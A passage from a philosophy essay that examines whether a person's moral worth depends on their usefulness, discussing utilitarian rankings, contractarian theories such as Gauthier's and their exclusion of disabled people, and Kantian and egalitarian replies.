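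So a utilitarian can accept the priority claim without the ranking claim, which would require counting each of the surgeon's own years as more than 1. The grounding claim leads to the regress again. Anyone who holds it has to leave out the column of own years, but the 40 years in the next column are the patients' own years, so they have to leave out those too.

The column of own years also creates inequalities. If an illness makes each of the clerk's remaining years half as good, his total falls to 10, and a utilitarian will prefer to save a healthy person of the same age. This preference has nothing to do with usefulness, and many people find it harder to accept than the surgeon's advantage. It also raises a doubt about how much equal weight gives the clerk, since a critic may reply that counting his years equally with anyone else's gives equal worth to years rather than to people.

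### Are people only containers of welfare?

The American philosopher Tom Regan pressed this doubt in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He argued that utilitarians treat an individual like a cup of sweet or bitter liquid, in which only the liquid has value. Regan concluded that individuals must have a value of their own, distinct from the value of their experiences.

The objection is that utilitarians value people for their usefulness to a total instead of their usefulness to others. A contented hermit may help no one, but his well-being still adds to the total. If he dies and someone equally well off takes his place, nothing seems to be lost. Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, writes in *Practical Ethics* that on this view it is "as if sentient beings are receptacles of something valuable".

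Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a pig that would have had two more good years, and breeds another that has two good years instead. Singer distinguished two ways for utilitarians to judge this. On the total view, we should increase the total amount of pleasure, whether by pleasing existing beings or by adding new ones, so the new pig makes up for the old one. On the prior existence view, we count only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we decide, so the new pig does not make up for the two good years the old one lost. Persson (1995) recounts in *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable* that Singer at first tentatively suggested applying the total view to animals without self-consciousness and the prior existence view to beings who have it. Singer dropped this suggestion in the second edition of *Practical Ethics* because he thought preference utilitarianism, which judges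 outcomes by how far they satisfy what beings want, distinguished sharply enough between the two groups by itself.

The idea is that a self-conscious being has wants about its own future, that killing it frustrates those wants, and that satisfying somebody else's wants does not make up for this. To support this, Singer suggested that we think of each want as a debt that is merely cancelled when the want is satisfied. But then even the happiest possible life has a net value of zero, and it is hard to see why a world of happy people would be better than an empty one. Singer acknowledged the difficulty and later gave up preference utilitarianism for a view on which pleasure is what counts, which brings back the question of why a person could not be replaced.

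Richard Yetter Chappell offers a different reply in "Value Receptacles" (2015) and again in a textbook chapter with Darius Meissner, "The Separateness of Persons Objection" (2023). The chapter describes Connie the Consequentialist, who has enough anti-venom to save one of two poison victims. Because the total will be the same either way, she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 note and two tens. Chappell agrees that Connie is making a moral mistake but denies that utilitarians have to make it. They can say that each person's happiness is a separate good, which we should want for that person's sake. On this view, Connie should feel torn and regret the death of the victim she cannot save. Similarly, an art lover may smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still mourn the one she lost.

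This seems right about what Connie should feel, and it partly meets Velleman's demand that we want what is good for people out of concern for them. But Chappell's distinction does not change what consequentialism implies about killing and replacing people. If Connie could painlessly kill one man and create another with an equally good future, the two futures would be separate goods of equal size, and it would be permissible for her to do it, though with regret.

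To change the verdict, a utilitarian has to deny that possible people count in the same way as actual people. Will Kymlicka, whose argument Lamb reports, suggests a reason to do so. If utilitarianism starts from a duty to treat people with equal consideration, it concerns people who exist, because "non-existent people do not have moral claims". If it starts from the aim of producing as much good as possible, people matter as the places where the good occurs, and Regan's cup analogy is fair. A utilitarian who starts from equal consideration can say that the man Connie kills has lost something and that nobody has gained. But it then becomes difficult to explain what is wrong with deliberately having a child who will only suffer, since that child also has no claim before it exists.

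None of this affects the choice between the surgeon and the clerk, because the surgeon's patients already exist or will exist in any case. Chappell's reply is enough for that choice. A doctor who gives the surgeon the dose can recognise that the clerk's death is a loss for the clerk's own sake, and that the patients' lives do not cancel that loss.

### The separateness of persons

A trip to the dentist is worth the discomfort because the patient who suffers now is the one who benefits later. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarians extend this way of choosing from one person to a whole society, and so do not "take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick similarly argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a person used for others' benefit does not get "some overbalancing good from his sacrifice", and that his is the only life he has.

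If the doctor saves the surgeon, the clerk dies and gets nothing from her later operations. If the doctor saves the clerk, the surgeon and her four patients die, and nobody compensates them. Since at least one person loses the only life they have whatever the doctor does, the lack of compensation cannot by itself be a reason to save the clerk or toss a coin. Nozick's charge that utilitarians use people, or treat them as mere means, also fits badly here, since the clerk's death does not help the surgeon.

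R. M. Hare gave a more general utilitarian answer to the objection in 1985, arguing that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests, as utilitarians do. Chappell and Meissner add that nearly everyone accepts some sacrifices without compensation, such as taxes on high incomes that fund help for the poor. They also mention a veil-of-ignorance argument. If the surgeon, the clerk and the four patients did not know which of the six they were, all would choose to save the surgeon, since that would give each a 5 in 6 chance of living, compared with 1 in 6 if the doctor saved the clerk. The clerk may object that he does know which of the six he is.

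A better objection is that utilitarians add up small benefits to many people until they outweigh a great loss to one person. T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones, a worker at a television station, has had an accident in the transmitter room. To spare him an hour of severe pain, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a football match that very many people are enjoying. It seems clear that the station should help Jones, however many people are watching.

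Godwin's fire resembles this case, since each reader of *Telemachus* is cured of some error or vice while the valet dies. The surgeon's case is different, because each of her patients has as much at stake as the clerk. So a person who agrees with Scanlon about Jones can reject Godwin's conclusion and still give the surgeon the medicine. This priority claim is much more limited than the utilitarian one, since only benefits comparable to a life can count against a life.

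Derek Parfit defended adding up small benefits by considering the principle that we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of people another minute. A year is about half a million minutes. If we apply the principle once for each person in a community of just over a million, everyone gains a year. If we instead give everyone else an extra minute each time, everyone gains about a million minutes, or two years. Following the principle therefore leaves everyone worse off. Chappell and Meissner argue that the value of one such choice does not depend on how often we make it, so the minutes are better even when we choose only once.

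This is a strong argument against treating small benefits as nothing. But in Parfit's community, everyone takes a turn at gaining the year and ends up better off, whereas when doctors or rescuers choose by usefulness, the same sort of person keeps losing. Even over many fires, the valet would keep losing to archbishops who write novels. The argument shows that the readers' benefits count for something in total, but not whether anyone could justify the result to the valet.

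Parfit also suggested that we should help Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers, and that benefits to worse-off people matter more. On that view, a year of life for a poor valet could matter more than a year for an archbishop, reversing Godwin's ranking. But the extra weight is finite, so the benefits to enough of the archbishop's readers would still outweigh the benefit to the valet.

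### Rich countries and poor countries

Once effects on other people count, there is no obvious place to stop counting them. In his doctoral thesis *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Nick Beckstead argued that our actions matter most for their effect on how humanity develops over the very long run. He suggested in the introduction that saving lives in poor countries may have much smaller "ripple effects" than saving lives in rich ones, because rich countries produce more innovation and their workers are more productive. By ordinary humanitarian standards, he wrote, the two are about equally important, but it now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", other things being equal.

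Beckstead's words are tentative, and he was illustrating a way of thinking rather than defending a policy. In terms of the table, his claim is about other people's years, and he did not say that people in rich countries have more moral worth. Other things are also not equal, because saving a life costs far less in a poor country. If a donor could save a hundred people there for the price of saving one person in a rich country, the donor should prefer to save the one only if the ripple effects of that life were worth about as much as ninety-nine other lives.

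Longtermism is the view that shaping the far future is a key moral priority. Émile Torres, a critic of the view, has repeatedly quoted the passage as evidence that longtermism favours people who are already privileged. Beckstead could fairly reply that he was comparing effects and not people, but there is a real problem behind the criticism. A child in a poor country is likely to be less productive mainly because of where she was born. If her low productivity then counts against saving her, her poverty becomes a reason not to help her. Equal weight doesn't prevent this, because her own years of life would count fully and she would still be passed over for someone more productive.

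The factual premise is also doubtful, because nobody knows the long-run effects of saving one more person in a rich or a poor country. Innovation has produced nuclear weapons as well as vaccines, and people in rich countries tend to cause more pollution. Andreas Mogensen has since asked whether private donors may act on reasoning like Beckstead's even where public institutions may not.

### When the effects are negative

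Michael Plant draws a different conclusion from indirect effects in *The Meat Eater Problem* (2022). Many people think we should save strangers' lives when we can do so cheaply, and that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on farms. But most of the strangers will eat meat if they survive, so anyone who takes the animals' suffering seriously has to ask whether saving the strangers does more harm than good.

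Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman would live another 40 good years and eat 30 factory-farmed chickens a year, or 1,200 in all. If each chicken's suffering is as bad as losing a thirtieth of a good human year, about twelve days, the chickens' suffering exactly cancels the good of her survival. If it is worse, the total is negative, and a utilitarian has a reason to let her die.

The numbers are very uncertain. Farms may not raise one fewer chicken for each one that somebody doesn't buy, and people also take over land where wild animals would have lived, perhaps in bad conditions. The problem also counts against Beckstead's suggestion, since people in rich countries tend to eat much more meat. A donor could both save the woman and pay for better chicken farms, though a strict utilitarian would then ask why the donor doesn't spend all her money on the farms.

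Under the two-part value, good effects on others, as in the surgeon's case, only break ties or favour one patient over another, and both patients have a claim to help. Plant's problem shows that bad enough effects can outweigh the whole of a patient's claim, even when there is plenty of medicine. The woman's welfare still has the same weight as anybody else's. But people who think she has moral worth usually mean that someone standing next to her with the medicine ought to give it to her, and equal weight does not guarantee that.

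### Rules that ignore usefulness

Most utilitarians think that doctors should not calculate how many chickens their patients will eat. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare explains why by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we follow simple learned principles, such as keeping promises and caring for our own children. At the critical level, we choose those principles by asking which would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. An "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no bias could do all his thinking at the critical level. Human beings make too many mistakes and deceive themselves too easily, so they should mostly follow the principles. Godwin had made a similar point when he weighed the rescue of Fénelon against the habit of family affection.

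Godwin's own judgement shows why a rule against ranking people by usefulness might be good. In the reply to Parr, he regretted choosing the author of a book as his example, and thought few people would have hesitated to save Napoleon Bonaparte if his survival were necessary to prevent despotism or anarchy. In the same pamphlet he called the new ruler of France an "auspicious and beneficent genius" and predicted that the French would be free, but Napoleon crowned himself emperor three years later.

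The case for a rule that ignores usefulness depends partly on how well doctors can identify the useful patient. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two patients, and one of them would go on to provide 40 years of life to other people, but she isn't sure which. If she tosses a coin, she saves the useful patient half the time, which provides 20 years on average. If she can pick the right patient 60% of the time, the average is 24. The gain of 4 years is small, and it could easily disappear if patients started to fear hospitals, or if doctors took people like themselves to be the useful ones. If she can pick the right patient 95% of the time, she gains 18 years over the coin toss, so ignoring usefulness would lose many more years of life. It is often hard to predict who will do good over a lifetime, but easy to check who works in an intensive care unit. So the same reasoning that supports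 ignoring usefulness in ordinary times can support priority for clinical staff in a pandemic.

Some non-utilitarians also accept that family cannot always come first. According to Lamb, the political philosopher Brian Barry held that moral rules should be chosen impartially, but that people may favour their families in daily life. Yet Barry accepted that you should refuse to plant a bomb that would kill thousands, even if terrorists will kill your family for refusing. He objected that Godwin would have us sacrifice a parent for even a slight gain in future utility. Lamb replies that Godwin also let people provide for their own families first in ordinary cases, and that he had an unusually high opinion of *Telemachus*.

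The rule gives the clerk equal treatment as long as the facts are favourable, but it doesn't give him equal worth. If equal worth means equal weight for his welfare, he had it without the rule, even when the doctor chose the surgeon. If it means an equal claim to be saved, the rule only makes doctors act as if he had one, because the reason for the rule is that doctors are bad at judging usefulness and patients would otherwise be frightened. Hare's archangel has neither problem, so he would save the surgeon.

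Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could keep the two levels separate. A doctor who sincerely believes that the clerk's claim is as strong as the surgeon's cannot also believe that the claims are equal only because doctors make mistakes. Hare could answer that people do something similar when, for example, a judge follows rules of evidence that she knows will sometimes exclude the truth. The comparison shows that people can follow such a rule, but the judge does not have to believe that the excluded evidence is false. If the clerk asks what would happen if the doctor became much better at predicting usefulness, an honest utilitarian doctor has to tell him that he would lose his equal chance.

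## Contract theories and people who cannot contribute

The clerk might prefer a rule he could insist on himself to one that depends on doctors being bad at prediction. Social contract theories seem to offer something like this, because they treat moral or political rules as terms on which people would agree to live together. But some people can insist on more than others. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined creatures who could not insist on any terms.

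Hume imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. Our dealings with them would not amount to society, which "supposes a degree of equality". He says that people already stand in this relation to animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted to think they had the same relation to the native peoples of America, and so threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity.

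For Hume, rules of justice such as respect for property are conventions that people keep because everyone who takes part gains from them. The strong would gain nothing by keeping them with creatures who cannot hit back. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, identifies the missing condition as a rough equality of power. These creatures could still be useful to the strong. Baier (1980) observes in *Hume on Resentment* that they are rational enough to obey, to give up what they have and to resent their position, so the strong could make them work in the fields.

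Hume denied that a contract among our ancestors could bind us, but his creatures are a problem for modern contract theories. The problem is much worse for contractarians, who ask what self-interested people would agree to, than for contractualists, who ask what we can justify to each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces contractarianism to Hobbes and contractualism to Kant. If one of Hume's creatures asks why we took its harvest, a contractarian looks for something we lose by taking it and finds nothing. A contractualist looks for a principle that permits taking it and that we could defend to the creature, and may well not find one.

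Contractarians come closest to the grounding claim because they make moral duties depend on what others have to offer. But a person earns a place in the agreement through bargaining power, which is not quite the same as usefulness. The slaves in Hampton's example were useful but got no rights, because their owners could take their work by force. Someone who could burn down the town gets a place even if he produces nothing, because contractarians count protection from attack, as well as the gains from cooperation, as a motive for agreeing. Hobbes thought that the buyer sets a man's price, but in a contractarian morality the man must also be able to withhold what others want from him.

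### Gauthier's bargain

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier gave the most complete modern version of this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that people who aim only to get as much of what they want as they can, whatever that is, would have reason to accept moral constraints.

Gauthier restricts the starting point from which people may bargain. He adapts a proviso from John Locke, by which nobody may better his own position by worsening someone else's. He illustrates the reason with a story about masters who free their slaves, to save the cost of coercion, on condition that the slaves go on serving them. Once free, the slaves see no reason to keep a bargain they accepted only because they were enslaved. Gauthier thinks a bargain lasts only if it starts from what people could have got without forcing each other.

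If A and B cooperate, they get 10 between them, which is 4 more than the 6 they would get separately. They now have to divide this surplus. At most, A can claim 8, which would leave B no better off than before, and B can claim 6. Gauthier measures how much each gives up as a fraction of what each could have gained:

relative concession = (claim − share) ÷ (claim − what the person gets alone)

If they settle on 7 for A and 3 for B, A has conceded a quarter of the most he could concede (1 out of 4), and B has conceded three quarters. B can complain that she is giving up far more. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, is to choose the division that makes the largest proportionate concession as small as possible. That is 6 for A and 4 for B, where each concedes half. A still ends up with more because he started with more. In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as a bargain and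 looked instead for the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, which in this example is the same division.

It remains to show that A and B should keep their agreement. Suppose that cheating would have these results:

| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | A 6, B 4 | A 3, B 6 |
| **A cheats** | A 8, B 1 | A 4, B 2 |

A and B each get more by cheating, whatever the other does. If both cheat, they are back to 4 and 2, though both would do better if neither cheated, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier answers that we should choose what sort of person to be, rather than choosing each act separately. He recommends becoming a "constrained maximizer", someone who keeps agreements with people who are disposed to keep theirs.

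Being honest benefits you only if other people can often tell whether you are honest. Suppose that B always gets 4 if she is honest. If she is a cheat, A recognises this with probability p and refuses to deal with her, which leaves her with 2. Otherwise she gets 6. Cheats therefore average 6 − 4p, which is less than 4 whenever p is more than a half. Many critics have doubted that it is rational to keep a promise just because it was rational to become someone who keeps promises. The argument is also less reassuring for people who are easily fooled. A man with an intellectual disability might work hard and trust everyone, and on this reasoning others could still gain by cheating him.

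### The third person

If a third person, C, can do nothing alone and including him reduces the total by 1, the three would have 9 to share. That is more than the 6 they would have if everybody worked alone, but A and B can already get 10 without C, so any agreement that includes him leaves them worse off. They gain nothing by bargaining with him, and on Gauthier's theory they owe him nothing. The proviso does not protect C either, because Gauthier accepts it on the ground that it makes cooperation possible, and nobody expects to cooperate with C.

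Gauthier accepted this. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people disabled from birth, for whom he used harsher words, "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He thought old people were different because they had earned their benefits through earlier work, so our retired clerk has a claim. He also thought that talk of helping disabled people to lead productive lives conceals the real issue when the services cost more than they could ever produce.

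C's problem is that he has nothing to offer and no means of causing trouble. His inability to negotiate or sign anything does not matter because, as Eggers points out in *A challenge to contractarianism*, the agreement is purely hypothetical, so the theory does not require anyone to express consent. Being a brilliant lawyer would not help C if the rest of his situation stayed the same.

A contractarian can say that people who contribute are free to be kind to those who cannot, and Hume would say that humanity requires it. In *The Disabled Contract*, Beaudry imagines a "rotten" social contract that might result from relying on kindness. Disabled people put up with exclusion from an economy that suits everyone else, and in return the others meet their basic needs. When times are hard, the others cut this support first, and the people who depend on it cannot enforce the deal. They are then in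 much the same position as the creatures Hume described, who are too weak to make others feel the effects of their resentment.

### Justice as reciprocity and its critics

In a 1990 article, the American philosopher Allen Buchanan gave the name "justice as reciprocity" to the idea that only people who contribute, or at least can contribute, to a cooperative scheme have claims of justice. He contrasted it with "subject-centered" justice, on which people's claims rest on their own features, such as their needs, and not on their power to help or harm others. Brian Barry had objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that theories of mutual advantage get the point of justice backwards, since people usually think that justice matters most when power is very unequal, which is when Hume thinks it lapses.

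Gauthier has a good answer to some charges of exclusion. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills argued that real social contracts have been agreements among men, or among white people, to dominate everyone else. Gauthier can call such agreements irrational, because women and black people can contribute as much as anyone, and excluding them loses the gains from cooperating with them, but he cannot give this answer about C.

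Buchanan also pointed out, in 1993, that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how other people have arranged society. A man who cannot read might be a good farmhand in one society and unemployable in another. If the people who can already contribute choose the arrangement, they also decide who has claims of justice, and a theory of reciprocity gives the others no standing to complain about the choice. Later, Buchanan and three colleagues stressed the drawbacks of a more inclusive arrangement, comparing a fully inclusive society to a family that plays only the card games its youngest child can understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) suggests a better comparison, with a collection of games. Everyone can play some of them, others need a change of rules, and no one can play them all. This makes C's exclusion look less inevitable, but some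 people may still be unable to contribute under any arrangement.

The criticism also applies to John Rawls, even though he was a contractualist. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class or talents. This protects poor and untalented people, because any of the choosers might turn out to be one of them. But Rawls simplified the problem by supposing that citizens are "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", so the choosers know that they will not turn out to be C. If they had an equal chance of being A, B or C, they would give up 1 to avoid the risk of being left with nothing. Since they know that they are A or B, they would lose the 1 and gain nothing in return.

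Rawls postponed the case of disabled people rather than claiming that they matter less, and according to Beaudry he admitted that he might lack "the ingenuity to see how the extension may proceed". Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that their case is too important to postpone. She thinks the contract tradition confuses who chooses the principles with whom the principles are for. Perhaps only people who can reason and negotiate are able to choose principles, but it doesn't follow that the principles should serve only them. A trust, for example, can benefit a baby who cannot read the deed.

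Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe intellectual disabilities, objects in *Love's Labor* (1999) that everyone depends on others' care for part of life, and that someone has to provide it. A theory that starts from independent contributors leaves out the people who need care and underestimates what their carers need, since a carer spends her working day helping someone who cannot help her in return.

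### Can contractarians include C?

Lawrence Becker (2005) tried to answer such objections on the contractarians' own terms. He imagined a "tough crowd" of selfish hard bargainers and argued that even they would provide for disability, because they know that they or people they love may become disabled. If one person in fifty will one day need care that costs 50, a premium of 1 from everyone covers it, and most people would think that a good buy. Someone who pays for years and then has a stroke can claim care as a policyholder.

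But C already needs the care and has nothing to pay with. To include him, the other fifty would have to pay 2 each for the same cover. They might agree to this if they did not know whether they were C, but Gauthier's bargainers know who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a contractualist could defend equal premiums more easily, because nobody could reasonably reject them. The contractarian version leaves out people disabled from birth unless their parents insured them before anyone knew of the disability, and the parents would have bought that policy for their own reasons.

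Contributors may also care about people who cannot contribute. Suppose B is C's sister and refuses to cooperate with A unless their agreement provides for C. A then has to choose between the 4 he gets alone and a share of the 9 left after paying for C. The surplus is now 3, and an equal split gives A 5.5 and B 3.5. Both do better than alone, and C gets his care. Andrew Cohen has defended a similar arrangement for animals, in which Bob agrees to a contract with Jane only if she recognises the moral standing of his dog, Rosko. If Jane then hurts Rosko, she wrongs both Bob and the dog.

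Jane owes the duty to Rosko himself, but only because Bob is fond of him. Like the final value of Lincoln's pen, Rosko's standing depends on a relation to something else. If C's sister dies or stops caring about him, C loses his protection at the next renegotiation, and a person whom nobody loves has no protection. Julia Tanner adds that contractors may protect only the animals they like, and only when this does not conflict with their other interests.

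A might also tell B that if she is fond of her brother, she can support him from her own share. A would keep his 6, and B would have 3, which is still better than 2. Gauthier wanted to keep such attachments out of the bargain partly because they let others exploit people's affection. Excluding them protects B from A, but it also leaves C with no one to bargain for him. This is close to Kittay's complaint about carers.

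Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that contractarians can give all human persons equal standing in some respects, and give many animals enough standing to require decent treatment. He thinks contractarianism may also allow some beings more moral standing than others, but denies that this has to lead to oppression. If a being's standing depends on what others would agree to, it is hard to see what would keep a contractarian from ranking some beings above others, except that humans have roughly equal power.

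Another way to include C is to count more things as contributions. Becker observed that many disabled people contribute already, and that others would if someone paid for training or equipment. It is in A's and B's interest to pay if it costs 3 to enable C to produce 5, but not if it costs 5 to enable him to produce 3, in which case C remains excluded. Christie Hartley goes further and argues that people with severe cognitive disabilities can contribute to a society based on mutual respect by engaging in relationships with others. Sean Aas suggests that complying with society's basic institutions counts as a contribution.

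People contribute in important ways that wages do not reflect. But C's smile counts for A and B as bargainers only if it is worth more to them than the 1 it takes to support C, and only if they cannot enjoy it without giving something in return. It may be worth a great deal to his sister and nothing to A. Hartley avoids this difficulty because she is a contractualist and does not suppose that people bargain for as much as they can get. On her argument, though, C's place still depends on what he does for other people. The argument also leaves out anyone who cannot engage with others at all, such as a person who is permanently unconscious.

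### Trust instead of bargaining

Perhaps it is a mistake to think of the social contract as a bargain. In *Justice through Trust* (2005), Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis trace that picture to a nineteenth-century theory of commercial law, in which each party must get something in exchange. They instead see the contract as a way for people to build trust. Following Baier, they take trust to mean accepting someone else's power over something you care about, confident that the other person will not use it to do harm. On Baier's account, the handshake began as a way for two people to put their weapon hands under each other's control. People who could never bargain can trust in something like this way. Small children trust adults, Sesha Kittay trusts her carers and withdraws her trust when they do not deserve it, and a stray dog can come to trust a household.

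Silvers and Francis also explain why bargainers should care about people like C. Cooperation works better when people expect each other to keep commitments without constant enforcement. A learns little about whether B is trustworthy from watching her keep agreements with people who could punish her. He learns more from how she treats C, who can neither reward nor punish her. Someone who treats the powerless well earns a reputation for trustworthiness, and third parties become more willing to cooperate with her. The argument is ingenious because C's lack of bargaining power, which excluded him from Gauthier's agreement, is what makes others' treatment of him informative.

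This argument still protects C for the sake of A and B. If B could neglect him without anyone ever finding out, A would trust her just as much, and the argument would give B no reason not to neglect him. The idea that disabled people contribute by trusting has a similar problem. Francis and Silvers suggest that when people who depend on others put aside their fear of betrayal or neglect, they create a better atmosphere for everyone. A patient who is frightened of his carers, perhaps with good reason, would then contribute less, which seems an odd reason to owe him less. Silvers and Francis concede that people in deep comas or persistent vegetative states presumably cannot trust, although A could still learn something from how B treats them.

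Silvers and Francis also say that people will trust an agreement only if they had standing in its development, and that it should respond to their differences without putting them at a disadvantage. Their example is sheltered workshops, where blind people made brooms for much less than ordinary workers earned. The workers contributed, but on terms that critics came to see as exploitation. If inclusion is a requirement in its own right, and not just a way to keep people's trust, it protects C directly. But then it looks like an assumption that C matters, which is what the contract was supposed to explain. Nussbaum had doubted "whether the rabbit of justice can really be pulled out of the hat" of self-interest. The trust argument derives more of justice from self-interest than Gauthier's did, but not all of it.

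### From Rawls to Scanlon

Rawls's defenders have an easier task, because they do not have to start from self-interested people who know their own strength. Henry Richardson proposed dropping the assumption that nobody has severe and permanent disabilities. Nussbaum agreed that this would avoid most of the exclusion, but thought Rawls's theory would no longer be much of a contract theory without the requirement of reciprocity.

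Cynthia Stark (2007) proposed a smaller change. Rawls's choosers first settle the general principles of justice, and then, as the veil lifts a little, they write a constitution. Stark keeps the assumption of full cooperation at the first stage and drops it at the second. The choosers then know that any of them might turn out to be unable to contribute, so they have reason to guarantee everyone a minimum that meets basic needs. C gets this minimum because any chooser might turn out to be in C's position, whether or not C has a sister to ask for it.

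His position still differs from A's and B's, because the principles for sharing the benefits of cooperation were settled on the assumption that there was no one like him. The change also may not help everyone. Rawls's citizens have two "moral powers", the ability to form and revise an idea of a good life and the ability to act on a sense of justice. Harry Brighouse pointed out that relaxing the requirement to cooperate does not help people whose cognitive disabilities leave them without these powers. Sophia Wong replies that people with severe intellectual disabilities can acquire them with enough support, and that a just society should treat everyone as having the potential to do so. This seems a good policy, because we often underestimate people, but some people may lack that potential.

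Stark's reason for changing the assumption at the second stage has to be that a society which left C with nothing would be unjust to him, since he contributes no more at that stage than at the first. T. M. Scanlon puts this sort of reason at the centre of his theory. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement.

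Suppose A and B propose the principle that people who contribute nothing may go without care. C would lose everything under this principle, whereas providing for him would take only half a unit from each of A and B. Anyone in C's position could reasonably reject it. He does not have to threaten A and B or offer them anything, and he does not even have to be able to state his objection, because we can ask what reasons someone in his position would have. If A says that C is no use to him, he is only describing the burden of helping, which we have already counted. That burden does matter, and A and B could reasonably reject a principle that required them to spend 9 of the 10 units on C's care. But C's claim has weight whether or not he can give anything in return.

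All of this assumes that A and B owe C a justification. In his lecture notes *Contractualism on animals (1)*, Peter Carruthers shows that if rational agents look for rules that none of them could reasonably reject, without relying on any prior belief about the standing of animals, they will not agree to give animals basic rights. The same reasoning threatens to exclude human beings who are not rational agents. In *The Animals Issue* (1992), Carruthers included all human beings by arguing that there is no sharp line between those who are rational agents and those who are not, so trying to draw one would invite abuse. That is a sensible precaution, but it protects C for the sake of the people whom a badly drawn line might leave out.

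Scanlon does not rely on such dangers. He thinks we owe justification to beings who can assess reasons, and that being "of human born" is a strong reason to give a person the same status even if he will never be able to assess any. C's claim then rests on his tie to us by birth, which he has whether or not anyone is fond of him or finds him useful. A critic may ask why birth should matter so much. One could instead base C's claim on a capacity he has, such as the capacity to suffer, but Hume's animals have that too.

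## Worth that does not depend on usefulness, and the problem of degrees

Someone like C, who has nothing to offer A and B, still has a claim on them if something about him gives him worth apart from what he does for others. Kant came to think that reason gives people this worth. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, quotes a note in which Kant admits that he once thought knowledge alone did honour to humanity, and despised "the know-nothing rabble", until Rousseau corrected him. Although Kant no longer judges the common labourer by his usefulness, he still judges his own work that way, adding that he would find himself more useless than the labourer if he did not believe that his work could help to restore the rights of humanity.

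### Kant's argument and the right to vote

Kant starts from what we do when we choose something. Korsgaard reconstructs his argument roughly like this:

1. A rational being pursues something only if she thinks it is good.
2. Most of our ends are just things we want, and they are not good in themselves.
3. So we must be treating our own rational choice as what makes them good.
4. In doing so, we set a value on ourselves, as beings who can choose their ends.

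Suppose the retired clerk spends his Saturdays collecting old railway timetables. Timetables for trains that no longer run are not good in themselves, but he gets up early for them because they matter to him. On Korsgaard's reading, he is already treating himself as someone whose interests count.

One objection is that the source of other things' value need not be valuable itself. Korsgaard now answers that valuing a person just means treating her interests and choices as worth something, so the clerk values himself whenever he takes his hobby seriously. MacLean raises the related question of why worth should depend on rationality rather than, say, the ability to fly. For Kant, things are valuable because we value them, and only rational beings can value things. The Kant scholars MacLean reviews agree that Kant did not think we first discover a valuable property in people and then respond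 to it.

The clerk might still value his own humanity and nobody else's, just as a man can prize his own intelligence without caring about anyone else's. Korsgaard replies that humanity is more like citizenship than intelligence. If I say that I may vote here because I am a citizen, I cannot deny that other citizens may vote too. Kant thinks that in choosing our ends we claim a similar standing, as lawmakers in the realm of ends, on a ground that everyone else shares. Korsgaard also compares forcing someone to depriving him of his vote, and deceiving him to tampering with his ballot.

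The comparison explains well why usefulness would be irrelevant to moral worth. The surgeon and the clerk have one vote each, and nobody gets a second for saving lives. The comparison explains less well who counts as a citizen. For centuries, countries refused the vote to women and to people without property. An emperor could similarly say that his ends are good because he is the emperor. Korsgaard has to show that he is wrong about his own reasons. She argues that all our reasons get their force from our capacity to reflect and give ourselves laws, so being an emperor would give him reasons only through a capacity that his cook also has. He might accept this and still deny that the cook's reasons bind him. Korsgaard admits there are many concerns about whether the argument works.

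Kant also says that only morality makes a rational being an end in itself. If he meant that only good people have dignity, then dignity would be something we earn, like merit. Korsgaard thinks he believed that we realise our value only by choosing morally. But Kant also held that we can never be certain of anyone's deepest disposition, so we may not treat people of apparently bad character as mere means. Arneson objects to arguments of this sort that our ignorance gives us a reason to act as if people were equal but doesn't show that they are.

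### Worth without grades

Gregory Vlastos argued from ordinary practice. His essay "Justice and Equality" (1962) imagines a New Yorker who receives a convincing death threat from a gang. The city assigns him several police officers for weeks, at perhaps a hundred times what it spends on protecting anyone else. Nobody thinks this is unfair to other citizens, because he needs more protection to be as safe as they are, and nobody first asks whether he is a good neighbour or good at his job. Vlastos also points to parents, whose love for a child does not vary with the child's achievements. We constantly judge people's merits, but some of our concern for them does not depend on those judgments.

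Kekes quotes Vlastos's conclusion that "one man's well-being is as valuable as any other's". Vlastos's reason is that when people can enjoy the same goods, their enjoyment has the same value. Godwin could accept this but deny that the archbishop and his valet can enjoy the same things. The police example is more persuasive, but it shows what many of us already believe, and someone who ranks people could say that the city is wasting its money.

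Peter Singer bases moral claims on sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. In *All Animals Are Equal*, he says that people differ in every capacity one could test, including their capacities for pleasure and pain. He therefore treats equality as a rule that we should give the same weight to similar interests, whoever has them, rather than as a respect in which people are equal. This rule protects an infant and C, as long as they can feel, but it also protects rats. Arneson points out that if we have to choose between giving a child a toothache and giving a young rat a slightly worse one, Singer's rule favours sparing the rat.

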